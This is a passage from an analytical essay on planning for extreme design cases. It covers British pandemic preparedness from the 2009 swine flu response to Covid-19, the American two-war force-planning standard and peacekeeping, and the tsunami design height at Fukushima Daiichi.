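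The probability officials quoted alongside the scenario had a related flaw. In 2018 a senior official told the new health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. By the estimates in Hallett's report, the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 killed about 270,500 people in Britain, or roughly 2,700 a year over the century. Britain's smaller population in 1918 explains part of this eightfold gap, but most of it arises because the 3% chance covers pandemics of any severity and the figure of 750,000 deaths applies only to the reasonable worst case.

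Government economists valued each life saved at £1.6 million and found that the benefits of the stockpiles substantially outweighed their cost. A review commissioned by Hine judged their method robust, but the result depended heavily on how many deaths the measures would prevent in a severe outbreak. A planner needs the probability of a severe pandemic specifically to weigh those deaths properly.

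Local services also had much less capacity to handle the dead than the design case implied. In May 2009 the Home Office surveyed local plans in England and Wales. The regions were making progress towards coping with 55,000 additional deaths, but had gaps at 210,000 to 315,000 and larger gaps at 750,000. Hine thought it unsatisfactory to imply that local services could manage many thousands more deaths than they could.

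### The pandemic that turned out mild

Mexico and the United States confirmed human cases of a new H1N1 influenza, soon called swine flu, on 23 April 2009. British planners had expected two to four weeks' notice before a new virus arrived, but the first British cases appeared four days later, on 27 April. At that time, reports from Mexico listed 149 deaths among 878 cases, a death rate of 17%, although laboratories had confirmed the virus in only 18 of those deaths. On 29 April the prime minister announced that the stock of antivirals would grow from 33.5 million treatments to 50 million, enough for 80% of the population. Hine could not find a clear record of when ministers had decided this.

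Signs that the virus was mild also came early. By 30 April it appeared mild outside Mexico, and by 2 May the British cases suggested a milder pandemic than that of 1968. Scientists could not be sure, because they did not know how many people had caught the virus without seeing a doctor and so could not calculate a death rate. They also had to allow for a mutation or a more dangerous second wave. The official worst case fell as they learned more.

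| Date of planning figures | Share falling ill | Share of the ill who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | – | 1,000 more |

By 18 March 2010 Britain had recorded 457 deaths, including some healthy children and pregnant women. Hallett describes the overall impact as significantly smaller than that of a typical influenza season. Many people had believed the government was predicting 65,000 deaths, although England's chief medical officer had taken care to tell journalists that the July figure was not a prediction.

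### Ordering vaccine before the facts were in

Manufacturers need four to six months to make a vaccine for a new strain of influenza, so ministers had to place orders before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. Under the sleeping contracts, signed in 2007 with GlaxoSmithKline and Baxter Healthcare, they could buy between 30 million and 132 million doses. The larger number was enough to give everyone in the country two doses. On 8 May the government's emergency scientific advisers, known as SAGE, recommended ordering at once. On 26 June the government signed an order for the full 132 million.

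Ministers had asked for as much flexibility as possible. Baxter accepted a break clause, which allowed the government to cancel later deliveries, but GlaxoSmithKline refused one. In late July, when production was running below expectations, the government ordered another 30 million doses from GlaxoSmithKline to guard against a shortfall, bringing its total order from the company to 90 million.

The need for vaccine then fell. Trial data in October showed that most people would need only one dose of the GlaxoSmithKline vaccine. Vaccination began on 21 October, and by the end of November the pandemic had passed its peak. The priority groups contained about 13 million people, and the government's vaccine advisers saw no reason to vaccinate anyone beyond these groups and children under five. In December ministers used the break clause in Baxter's contract to stop its deliveries from the end of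 February. They had to negotiate with GlaxoSmithKline, but in April 2010 it agreed to supply just under 35 million doses instead of 90 million.

A break clause lets an authority order enough for the extreme case and cancel if events turn out to be ordinary, which makes a large early commitment easier to adapt. The British contracts of 2007 had no such clause. The government sought one only after the outbreak had begun, when it urgently needed the vaccine and had little room to bargain. Hine strongly supported buying in advance and recommended that future agreements include flexibility over quantities from the start. This seems to be the clearest practical lesson of 2009, because flexibility would have been useful whether the virus was mild or severe.

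### Nine weeks of containment

From 27 April to 2 July 2009, Britain followed a policy that officials called containment, though those involved hoped only to slow the virus and learn about it. Health workers took swabs from people with suspected infections, traced their contacts and gave them antivirals. Schools with a confirmed case closed, usually for a week, and in some of them every pupil was offered medicine. Until 19 May, staff also met direct flights from Mexico. Hine found that meeting the flights reassured people but had no real public health benefit and took skilled staff away from more useful work.

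On 6 May ministers decided to end the policy if there was clear evidence of sustained spread in the community, if scientists showed that the virus was no worse than seasonal influenza, or if cases overwhelmed the health service. This was an adaptive plan that began with a large response, which was supposed to be scaled back later.

Britain was slow to scale back containment during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Nobody had clearly defined sustained spread, and collecting evidence of it put more strain on already busy staff. On 19 May the Health Protection Agency, which led the work in England, advised giving preventive medicine in schools only to the closest contacts of cases, because healthy children were suffering side effects and many were not finishing their courses. Ministers did not agree until 10 June. A week later SAGE reported sustained spread in the West Midlands and around the Clyde,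 but containment continued for another two weeks.

Some people told Hine that the policy could last so long only because the virus was mild, and that a severe pandemic would have overwhelmed the staff sooner and forced ministers to change course. If they were right, an authority can't rely on events to end an excessive precaution, because the precaution can continue for longer when the event is less dangerous.

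Hine also heard that officials sometimes seemed to be fitting the response to the plan rather than to the virus. The framework assumed a severe pandemic and gave too little attention to a mild one. It also tied many decisions to the World Health Organization's alert phases, which track how far a virus has spread but not how ill it makes people. The Foreign Office, for instance, had planned to tighten its travel advice automatically at each new phase, but abandoned the idea when the change would have been out of proportion to the danger.

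### Was the response proportionate?

Peter Doshi, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised this kind of planning while the pandemic was still under way. In *How should we plan for pandemics?* (2009), he sorted epidemics by how many people they infect and how severe the illness usually is.

| Type | People infected | Usual illness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
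| 1 | Many | Severe | Influenza of 1918 |
| 2 | Few | Severe | H5N1 bird flu; SARS |
| 3 | Many | Mild | Influenza of 1957 and 1968 |
| 4 | Few | Mild | H1N2 influenza since 1988 |

Doshi argued that most new viruses have not been type 1, yet governments had planned almost exclusively for that type and responded as if they faced it in both 2003 and 2009. The 2003 outbreak was of SARS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus. Only 8,096 people are known to have been infected, but the accompanying quarantines, travel restrictions and fear caused at least $18 billion in losses.

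Alarm can also distort the evidence. The United States declared a public health emergency over swine flu when it had 20 cases and no deaths. Reports from testing laboratories rose nearly sevenfold the following week, and Doshi attributed part of the apparent growth to doctors testing patients they would not normally have tested. Doshi concludes that plans made only for type 1 epidemics may do more harm than they prevent when an epidemic is small or mild. For example, people who have heard too many alarms may ignore the next one.

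Doshi suggested that swine flu might prove to be type 3, and it did. But a health ministry has to act before it knows an epidemic's type, and its actions can affect the type. SARS may have infected few people partly because of the quarantines that Doshi counts among the costs of SARS.

The typology also has a problem with severity. By the estimate in Hine's review, about 2% of the people who caught the 1918 influenza died, so most people survived even the standard example of type 1. Covid-19 killed about 1% of the people it infected and gave most of the others a mild illness. A planner who classified it by the typical case would have put it in type 3, yet it killed over 225,000 people in Britain. The number of deaths is the number of people infected multiplied by the death rate, so a low death rate is enough for a catastrophe if nearly everyone is infected.

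Hine judged the 2009 response much more favourably, calling it "proportionate and effective" and the preparations good value for money. Nobody could establish how many deaths the measures had prevented. But ministers had faced the possibility of enormous losses, and the low death toll did not prove that they had been wrong to insure against them. This argument from expected loss works well for the stockpiles and vaccine contracts, which had to be ready before anyone could know how severe the virus was.

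It works less well for the later weeks of containment, when the policy hadn't changed in response to new evidence. Most of the case against the word "proportionate" comes from Hine's own account of those weeks, and a country can sensibly hold equipment for a catastrophe but still be wrong to use it on a mild disease. The two authors therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

Hine's first recommendation was that ministers should decide openly, early in a pandemic, how to keep the response proportionate. They could assume the worst and redirect staff and money until the evidence improved. This would give the best prospect of handling the outbreak, but it might cost a lot and harm other patients. Or they could act on their best estimate of the outbreak's severity and adjust as they learned more. This would usually cost less, but the health service might fail to cope if the outbreak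 worsened faster than the response could grow. Hine did not say which was better, and regarded the choice as partly political. In 2009 ministers had taken the first approach without consciously choosing to.

### The strategy of 2011

The Department of Health published a new pandemic strategy in November 2011, the year after Hine's review. It was still the only national pandemic strategy when Covid-19 arrived. The department adopted proportionality and flexibility as principles and said that officials needed plans for mild pandemics as well as severe ones. It also expected the plans to be adaptable to other diseases, including SARS, and a slogan of the time was "ready for flu, ready for anything".

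Hallett praises these aims but finds little planning to support them. The strategy's table of mild, moderate and high-impact pandemics described what to expect but included hardly anything about what to do. The strategy did not identify which restrictions would be justified if a disease killed 0.01% of patients, and which if it killed 10%. Officials noted in November 2018 and November 2019 that the strategy needed a "refresh", meaning minor changes, but they had not made them when the pandemic began.

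The planning scenario also stayed the same. Half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those who fell ill would die, which meant 837,500 deaths in the 2020 population of 67 million. Local services were to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks. The strategy said that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible and that local measures were unlikely to delay its spread for long. Healthy people would continue their normal lives for as long as possible, and the government would rely on advice except in extreme circumstances.

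### A coronavirus on the scale of influenza

Britain's national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each contained two scenarios for infectious disease, one for pandemic influenza and one for an "emerging infectious disease" modelled on SARS.

| Year | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the emerging disease scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
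| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19 was a coronavirus, like SARS, but it spread across the world as influenza does, so neither planning scenario fitted it. For a disease like SARS, officials planned to trace contacts and isolate patients, but only in an outbreak of about 2,000 cases. For influenza, they planned for tens of millions of cases, using medicines and vaccines made for influenza, and had no system for tracing contacts on that scale. Hallett argues that if officials had considered the two dangers together, they would have built a tracing system that could be expanded.

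Even the smaller plan, a national contingency plan for SARS, may not have existed. Risk assessments referred to it repeatedly between 2008 and 2019, but the inquiry asked the government for it and never received it. The inquiry obtained only interim plans that public health agencies had written for SARS in 2003 and for a related disease, MERS, in 2014.

The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived, and on 23 March 2020 it ordered people to stay at home. Nobody had planned for a lockdown, and officials who had spent years assessing how a pandemic might affect the country had not assessed the possible effects of their own response. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to begin a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. The Treasury had not considered how to support an economy in which most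 people had to stay at home. National output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown, and estimates of the total cost to the government exceed £376 billion.

### Three explanations for the failure

Without vaccines or restrictions, Covid-19 could have been nearly as deadly as the influenza in Britain's plan. If 90% of the population had caught it, with a death rate between 0.67% and 1.18%, the range in Hallett's report, about 400,000 to 710,000 people would have died. Overcrowded hospitals might have pushed the number higher. These figures don't support the explanation that Britain had planned for too extreme a case. A milder design case would have left the country with less of everything, and a more extreme one would hardly have helped, since it would mostly have meant a larger stock of influenza medicine.

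The extreme case did cause harm because of how officials used it. They left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because nobody could predict how well they would work. That is a sensible way to measure a danger, but the strategy then treated the resulting deaths as something to manage. Hancock told the inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong disease. As health secretary since July 2018, he had been responsible for the strategy and had an obvious reason to blame it. But Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment much more for handling emergencies than for preventing them. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed with the criticism. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a plan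 for when everything else failed.

The better explanation is that Britain prepared for only one kind of extreme case, an influenza pandemic. This accounts for the missing tracing system, the unsuitable medicines and the improvised lockdown. It is also Hallett's main finding: "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic." Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, replied that planners could not anticipate everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Experts across the Western world also regarded influenza as the greatest danger, and Hallett accepts that it still is. The inquiry's own expert witnesses said nobody could reasonably expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown virus.

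These are good reasons not to demand a separate plan for every disease, but weaker reasons for having no plan for a large coronavirus outbreak. Three of the four large outbreaks that Hallett lists from earlier in the century were of coronaviruses, and one expert witness called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020. Planning for one more scenario, a disease as deadly as influenza with no available medicine, would have raised most of the questions that officials had to answer in a few weeks in 2020.

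British planners were sceptical about stopping a pandemic before the mild one of 2009, which weakens the remaining possibility, that Britain learned too much from it. They had already concluded in 2007 that no practical travel restriction would keep a pandemic out and that borders should stay open. The experience of 2009 may have reinforced this scepticism by the time of the 2011 strategy, because containment had used more resources than anyone expected and some of the people Hine interviewed considered it pointless once a virus had spread beyond its place of origin. But officials did not decide that pandemics were usually mild, since they kept the worst case at 750,000 deaths and later raised it.

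In some respects officials learned too little. Hine had asked for a review of how they calculated and used their worst cases, and for a clear method of keeping the response in proportion. Fourteen years later Hallett made much the same criticisms. The mild pandemic may have done more damage by making the system look good, because it was too mild to expose the plan's faults. Hine called the response "highly satisfactory" while noting that it had not tested the arrangements as a severe pandemic would. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad still believed that the country was among the best prepared in the world.

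### Reforms since 2020

The government began to change its methods during the pandemic. In July 2021 a board responsible for preparing for pandemics of all kinds replaced one that had dealt only with influenza. In September the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the national risk assessment at the government's request, recommended several scenarios for each risk instead of one. It also advised officials to set priorities mainly by the harm an event could do and the country's ability to handle it, because likelihood is hard to estimate. The 2022 risk assessment replaced the two earlier disease scenarios with more general ones.

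Hallett found the wider reforms slow. In its resilience framework of December 2022, the government promised to consider options and develop plans, with some deadlines as late as 2030. A senior official told the inquiry that the framework came with no new money. A biological security strategy followed in 2023, with prevention and early detection among its aims. But by July 2024 the government had still not revised the 2011 pandemic strategy.

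Hallett recommended a new strategy for all emergencies that affect the whole country, to be thoroughly reassessed at least every three years, and a national pandemic exercise at least as often. Officials would stop relying on single worst cases and instead compare a range of scenarios, including the effects of the government's own interventions. They would also judge each risk against what the country could do about it. Outside "red teams" would challenge their assumptions, and an independent body would advise them. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given similar advice, but the inquiry could not tell exactly what the government was doing to follow it.

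The advice to give likelihood less weight would have helped in 2019, when officials had no scenario for a large coronavirus outbreak. But an authority that considers only possible harm has no way to limit its spending on remote dangers, which is the usual objection to maximin. Hallett recognises that a false alarm can cost more than an actual epidemic, and asks governments to avoid both complacency and overreaction.

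Building general capacity makes that balance easier. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some capabilities were useful in all of them. For example, a laboratory network that could expand quickly could have shown sooner in 2009 that swine flu was mild, which would have helped ministers relax their precautions. In 2020 it could have found more of the people infected with Covid-19, which would have helped ministers control the disease.

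## American forces built for major wars and used in smaller ones

American military planners have long assumed that a force able to win the largest war can also handle smaller conflicts and missions without separate preparation. They call these smaller conflicts and missions "lesser included cases". The belief is much like the British slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything". It simplifies planning because officials need to design the force for only one case. The assumption is reasonable for threats that differ from that case in size, but much less so for threats that differ in kind.

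The term was common in the Pentagon during the Cold War, but Stout (2014), in *(W)Archives*, suspects that the idea came from the First World War. After helping to defeat Germany, the US Army wrote its 1923 field regulations for war against a similar opponent. According to the preface, an army that could win such a war would "prove adequate to any less grave emergency".

### From global war to two regional wars

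During the Cold War, American forces were designed mainly to fight a Soviet attack on Western Europe. *Force Planning in an Era of Uncertainty* (Troxell, 1997) describes how Robert McNamara, defence secretary in the 1960s, wanted enough forces for two and a half wars: a Soviet attack in Europe, a Chinese attack in Asia and a smaller conflict elsewhere. He reasoned that forces able to cope with the worst of these could probably cope with surprises too. The United States never built a force that large, and in 1970 President Nixon lowered the standard to one and a half wars.

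An Army major, Richard Lunsford, attacked this arithmetic in *Defense Planning* in 1978. The fractions implied that a war in Europe equaled two or more limited wars. Lunsford argued that wars are not modular, because each has its own terrain, climate and politics, and troops have to train for the one they will fight. Lunsford also complained that planners had stopped counting the value of missions short of war, such as evacuating refugees.

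The collapse of the Soviet Union left planners without the main war they had designed American forces to fight. Colin Powell, then the country's most senior military officer, remarked in April 1991 that he was "running out of demons". Officials under President Bush settled on a new standard, the ability to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, and the Clinton administration confirmed it in 1993. Planners used scenarios for a war in the Persian Gulf and another in Korea, beginning about 45 days apart. For each war they allowed five Army divisions, four or five aircraft carrier groups, up to 100 bombers and one or two Marine expeditionary forces.

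Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Two-War Strategy Begins To Fade Away* (2005) lists the forces the Pentagon funded to meet the two-war standard: 10 active Army divisions, 12 large carriers, 20 fighter wings and three Marine expeditionary forces. Officials expected a force of this size to manage everything smaller, from disaster relief to counterterrorism. William Perry, defence secretary in 1996, said that regional war was now "neither lesser nor included", so officials had to plan for it explicitly. They still planned to use forces bought for the two wars for peacekeeping.

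### Peacekeeping with an army built for war

Peacekeeping soon became routine. The UN Security Council created 13 peace operations between 1948 and 1978, none in the next nine years, and 38 between 1988 and 1999. *Making Peace While Staying Ready for War* (Zeman, 1999), a Congressional Budget Office paper, examined how these operations affected American forces. The forces were about a third smaller than at the end of the Cold War but had mostly the same types of troops and weapons. American troop numbers peaked at 25,800 in the Somalia operation, 21,000 in Haiti and 26,000 in and around Bosnia. The Defense Department's extra costs for peace operations rose from about $200 million in 1990 to more than $3.6 billion in 1998.

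In 1998 the Army had an average of 28,000 soldiers on smaller missions, or 9% of its deployable active force. While one unit is abroad, a second is usually preparing to replace it and a third is recovering, so these missions could occupy up to about 27% of the force and leave the Army with less spare capacity than it seemed to have.

The burden also fell unevenly. Peace operations need many truck drivers, water purification units and civil affairs specialists, who work with local civilians. The Army kept a large share of these specialists in the reserves because it expected enough warning before a major war to call them up. The Somalia operation took three-quarters of the active Army's petroleum supply companies and all of its teams for managing movement through air terminals.

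Long missions made the shortage worse. A war plan can commit every unit at once, but a peacekeeping mission that lasts for years needs other units to relieve the first ones. The Army considered that more than 120 days away in a year strained soldiers and their families, and to stay within that limit it needed at least three units for every one deployed. In several specialities it had four or fewer active units, so it could keep only one abroad. Shorter tours are easier on soldiers but require more units. In *Bettering the Balance*, a summary of research at the RAND Arroyo Center, Hosmer, Leed and colleagues (1997) calculated that a mission using ten units ties up another 15 if tours last six months and another 20 if they last four.

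The Army also had to break up some units to fill others. Many peacetime units were 10% to 20% below their authorised strength, so they borrowed soldiers before they deployed. Hosmer and colleagues traced the 1,193 soldiers in ten military police companies in Somalia to 62 units. Counting only the ten deployed companies could understate the effect on the Army, because a unit that has lent out a key section may be unable to train or fight even if most of its soldiers are still at home.

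Command was difficult for similar reasons. The Army gave the Somalia mission to the 10th Mountain Division, but McNaugher, Johnson and Sollinger (2000) found in *Agility by a Different Measure* that soldiers attached from higher levels of the Army outnumbered the division's own by two to one. The division's units were spread over more than 100 kilometres, beyond the range of its radios, whereas in a war it expected to cover a front of about 30 kilometres. The supporting units had no chance to train together before they arrived.

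Peace operations required different skills from combat. Soldiers used to staying hidden on combat patrols had to make themselves visible on peacekeeping patrols, negotiate with rival factions, control crowds and judge when not to shoot. *Army Medical Support for Peace Operations and Humanitarian Assistance* (Davis, Hosek et al., 1996) found that even medical units faced a wider range of demands in Somalia and the Balkans than in the usual combat scenarios.

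Even a mission with modest aims could need a large force. Hosmer and colleagues explain that the American public tolerates few casualties when no vital national interest is at stake. Commanders therefore give high priority to protecting their own troops and bring overwhelming force to intimidate possible opponents. Both practices increase the number of soldiers needed.

### Lost readiness for a major war

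In surveys, almost two-thirds of Army leaders said their unit had become less ready for conventional war after a peace operation. The decline was largest in units that did traditional peacekeeping, which needed four to six months at home to recover. One mechanised infantry battalion left its armoured fighting vehicles in Germany when it went to Macedonia, so its soldiers could not practise driving or fighting from them for six months.

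Peace operations reduced the readiness of combat units the most, especially their ability to fight together as companies and battalions. Supply and medical units lost little because they do much the same work in war and peace. In one survey, fewer than a third of officers thought that peace operations had improved their unit's readiness, and those who did usually had tasks that overlapped heavily with those of war. These findings rest on commanders' own judgements, and one of the surveys covered only 57 officers, but they are consistent with the work the units did.

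Smaller missions also strained equipment and training budgets. Trucks built for paved roads carried relief supplies over dirt tracks in Somalia, and at times only one in five was usable. Congress usually repaid the cost of a mission, but often so late in the year that commanders had already cancelled exercises. Perry testified that this had reduced the readiness of three Army divisions in 1994, although by 1999 congressional auditors found that such problems had become less common.

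Some of the damage to readiness was avoidable. In Bosnia the Army brought extra gunnery simulators, used a former Yugoslav firing range and borrowed another in Hungary. Readiness there stayed fairly high, though the staffs of large units were too busy to practise planning a war.

The Marine Corps had less trouble. It exists to respond to many kinds of crises, and its seagoing units trained for 29 missions, including peacekeeping and disaster relief. They usually spent six months at sea and about 18 months at home, so the Corps already had replacements for units abroad. In 1999 one of these units, with 2,200 Marines, guarded refugee camps in Macedonia, according to Government Executive's *Peacekeeping efforts transform the military* (2000). When Zeman's office surveyed Marine units, 62% reported little effect on their training readiness and only 9% reported a decline.

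The Army and Marine surveys had different respondents, and the Army bore more of the burden. Even so, the comparison suggests that much of the Army's difficulty came from its design case, in which it would stay at home until a major war began and then bring its units up to strength.

### The case for preparing for the larger war

Planners had strong evidence for the assumption when they adopted the two-war standard. In the 1991 Gulf War, forces built to fight the Soviet Union quickly defeated Iraq. But as Stout notes, Iraq's army was a smaller and less competent version of the Soviet-bloc armies. The victory showed that the force could win a smaller war of the kind it was built for, but that part of the assumption had not been in doubt.

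Peacekeeping also provided some evidence. Pirnie and Francisco (1998) concluded in *Assessing Requirements for Peacekeeping, Humanitarian Assistance, and Disaster Relief* that American forces had clearly shown they could do this work and needed mostly marginal changes. McNaugher and colleagues report that many people in and around the Army still saw peacekeeping as a lesser included case. These people pointed out that the operations in Somalia, Haiti and Bosnia had succeeded, and that trained fighters are sometimes the best peacekeepers because their presence deters people from breaking the peace. But Hosmer and colleagues report that in Somalia, American attacks meant to intimidate the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed strengthened his support.

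Troxell's main argument is that the United States would lose far more by being unable to fight a second regional war than by turning down a fifth or sixth peacekeeping mission. It can also refuse such missions, leave them to other countries, or withdraw if a major war begins, while a health ministry has no such choice about an epidemic. In practice, though, Presidents Bush and Clinton accepted one mission after another, and Troxell concedes that troops withdrawn from a mission might need retraining before they could fight.

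The argument based on the harm of failure also depends on how often major wars and small missions occur. Suppose that in a decade the country faces one major war and ten small missions, and that losing the war would do 100 times as much harm as failing in one mission. A change that raises the chance of losing the war by one percentage point is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure in each mission by more than ten points. That is a demanding test, but a cheap change that hardly affects the chance of losing the war could pass it.

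Large forces may also prevent wars. Troxell argues that if the United States could fight only one war, an aggressor elsewhere might attack while American troops were busy. In 1994, for example, the United States was reinforcing South Korea during a crisis over North Korea's nuclear programme when it sent troops to Kuwait to deter Iraq. Troxell also cites 22 nearly simultaneous crises between 1946 and 1991 that led the United States to use or deploy military force.

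Critics replied that few crises become major wars and that the country had not fought two major wars at once even at the height of the Cold War. Troxell answers that American strength had deterred such wars. We can't tell from the absence of a second war whether this is right, because there would also have been none if nobody had planned to start one.

A more practical weakness was that the Army needed the same soldiers for major wars and smaller missions. According to its own analysis, fighting two major wars would take every deployable active unit and all the support units in the reserves. The Army could usually carry out smaller missions, but doing so made it less ready for the wars that justified its size.

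### Four ways to change the Army

Zeman compared four ways to improve the Army's peacekeeping while keeping it ready for war.

| Change | One-time cost | Annual cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one of three existing brigades on call in turn | Negligible | Saves $2 million | Takes soldiers from other units |
| Assign four existing brigades to peace operations | $30 million | $90 million | Leaves fewer units trained for war |
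| Convert one heavy division into support units | $940 million | Saves $60 million to $210 million | Makes a second war depend on reserve combat units |
| Add 20,000 soldiers for peace operations | Negligible | $1.9 billion | Costs far more than the other changes |

Converting a division to support troops is the most interesting of these options because the Army was also short of such troops for the two wars it was planning for. About 15,000 more drivers, military police and civil affairs specialists would have been useful both in Somalia and in Korea, though the Army would have had to give up tanks and artillery to get them. A smaller change might have been enough for a mission like Somalia. Hosmer and colleagues estimated that about 7,000 more support soldiers would have eliminated the shortage in supply, transport and similar services.

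Hosmer and colleagues opposed a separate peacekeeping force because its soldiers would train for combat only part of the time and opponents might respect them less. The force would also have to be large, or its members would constantly be abroad. McNaugher and colleagues thought such a force would wastefully duplicate units that the Army needed for war anyway. They preferred to make existing units easier to recombine, partly by equipping divisions and brigades with communications and intelligence equipment that the Army normally kept at higher levels. This equipment would also help the troops who arrived first in a major war.

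### Iraq, Afghanistan and the opposite failure

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with 248,000 troops and about 50,000 from its allies. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 had deployed nearly a million. *The Measure of a Superpower* (Goure, 2013) attributes much of the difference to better equipment. Precision weapons made up 7.5% of the munitions dropped from the air in 1991 and nearly 65% in 2003. Like the earlier invasion of Afghanistan, the 2003 invasion succeeded but turned into a long campaign against insurgents.

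The United States was now fighting two wars at once, but neither was the kind that the two-war standard described. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, had revised the standard in 2001 to include defending the homeland, and planners also allowed for occupying one defeated country. By 2005 officials had concluded that the standard still did not account for missions as long as the one in Iraq. They began work on a new one that gave roughly equal weight to homeland defence, the campaign against terrorism and conventional war. The Army worked on its counterinsurgency skills, and the Navy set up units to operate on rivers.

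Years of such fighting can leave a country less prepared for a major war. Goure quotes two defence experts who judged that the American military, with its commitments in Iraq and Afghanistan, could not fight even one war like that of 1991. They also blamed low budgets and old equipment. Goure, who wants a larger force, adds that over twenty years the military had shrunk by half while its activity, not counting those two wars, had quadrupled. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the weakness came from the small wars. The surveys of the 1990s are better evidence of how the damage occurs, because they found that combat units could lose skills in a deployment of only six months.

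Official priorities also changed quickly. In 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, argued that American forces and investments were still focused almost exclusively on traditional wars and should be rebalanced. In 2011 and 2012, a key question was how to divide money between irregular warfare and the long-term balance of power in the Far East. Weapons and trained units take years to build, so a force that follows each change of emphasis may always be late.

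### Planning by capabilities

Some analysts concluded that planners should stop relying on one or two standard wars. In *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (2012), Paul Davis of RAND describes an alternative called capabilities-based planning, in which officials buy capabilities useful in a wide range of circumstances and choose among them within a budget. RAND developed the main ideas in the 1990s, and the Defense Department adopted the approach in 2001. Writers on AI emergencies have since adopted the idea.

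Planners first list what they do not know about a possible war, such as how much warning they would have, how strong the enemy would be and how much allies would help. Each combination of answers is a scenario. Planners use computer models to find the scenarios in which the existing force would probably succeed or fail, and then test whether a new capability would turn failures into successes. They give more weight to success in many other scenarios than to an improvement in the standard one.

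In the 1990s this kind of analysis showed that American forces would probably fail in wars that began with little warning. A fairly small force with precision weapons that could arrive quickly would make success possible in many more of these cases, though only with some luck, such as effective allies. A planner who looked only at the standard scenario, with its longer warning, might have seen little reason to buy such a force.

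Planners can't use thousands of scenarios in every budget meeting, so they pick a few that are difficult in different ways. For a study of long-range conventional strikes, RAND chose one set of cases that required speed, another that required finding moving targets and a third that required destroying deeply buried ones. A force that succeeds in all the chosen cases should have a good chance in most other scenarios.

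Davis wants plans to be flexible enough to take on different missions, adaptable to new circumstances, and robust to shocks. Where planners can foresee a need to change course, they should decide in advance what will trigger the change. For needs they cannot foresee, they require capacity that can be put to other uses and an organisation that can react quickly.

In 1997 Troxell doubted that planners could do without specific wars. He argued that any force must eventually meet a list of demands, which is itself a scenario, and that Congress is more willing to pay for forces when it can see whom they would fight. Early experience supported his objection. Davis reports that some officials refused to discuss particular adversaries and often failed to choose what they could afford. The later method keeps scenarios but makes them more varied, which answers most of Troxell's criticism.

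The two-war standard has gradually weakened. The Pentagon's 2010 review tried to replace it with varied scenarios, including long stabilisation missions, but Goure complains that the review did not make clear how large the force should be. The 2012 guidance required American forces to defeat one aggressor while denying a second its aims or imposing unacceptable costs on it. The 2018 National Defense Strategy called for a force that could defeat one major power and deter aggression elsewhere.

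A lower standard saves a lot of money. Goure estimated in 2013 that a force able to win two regional wars would cost about $70 billion a year more than the planned defence programme, which averaged $550 billion. But countries that depend on American protection may worry about being attacked while American forces are already fighting another war. Troxell warned that if they expected to wait for help, they might build up their own forces, start regional arms races and perhaps seek nuclear weapons.

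## Nuclear power before and after the Fukushima accident

Nuclear plant designers choose a design case for each natural hazard at the site, such as the highest tsunami the plant must withstand. At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, they chose a height that was far too low, and in March 2011 a higher tsunami caused one of the two worst nuclear accidents in history. To avoid another extreme case, Japan then shut down all its reactors, and Germany decided to give up nuclear power within about ten years. Economists have since estimated that the closures also caused deaths, possibly more than the accident did.

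### A design case of six metres

The Tokyo Electric Power Company designed the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height the sea had reached at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The company also lowered the coastal bluff from more than 30 metres above the sea to 10 metres. This put the foundations closer to bedrock and made it cheaper to pump seawater for cooling. Engineers raised the assumed tsunami height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009.

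On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the plant (He and Tanaka, 2023, *Energy Saving May Kill*). The reactors had shut down automatically, but their fuel still gave off enough heat to melt without cooling. Seawater flooded most of the backup generators and the electrical panels that distributed their power, many of them in basements. Cooling failed, and three reactor cores melted.

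The company had known that such a wave was possible. In 2002 a government committee on earthquake research estimated a 20% chance, over the next 30 years, of a major tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench off the east coast. For any one stretch, including the one off Fukushima, the chance was about 6%, which is roughly 1 in 500 a year, or about 8% over the 40 years a plant might operate. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that an earthquake of this kind could send water to a height of 15.7 metres at the site.

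Executives doubted the committee's estimate, partly because there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method and built no new defences in the meantime. The company gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the regulator and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its power. It blamed the regulator for deferring to the industry it was supposed to control. Judges have disagreed about how much the warnings proved. Criminal courts acquitted the executives because they found the 2002 estimate too unreliable to make the accident foreseeable. In 2022 a civil court ordered four of the executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen in damages, but a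 higher court overturned that ruling in 2025.

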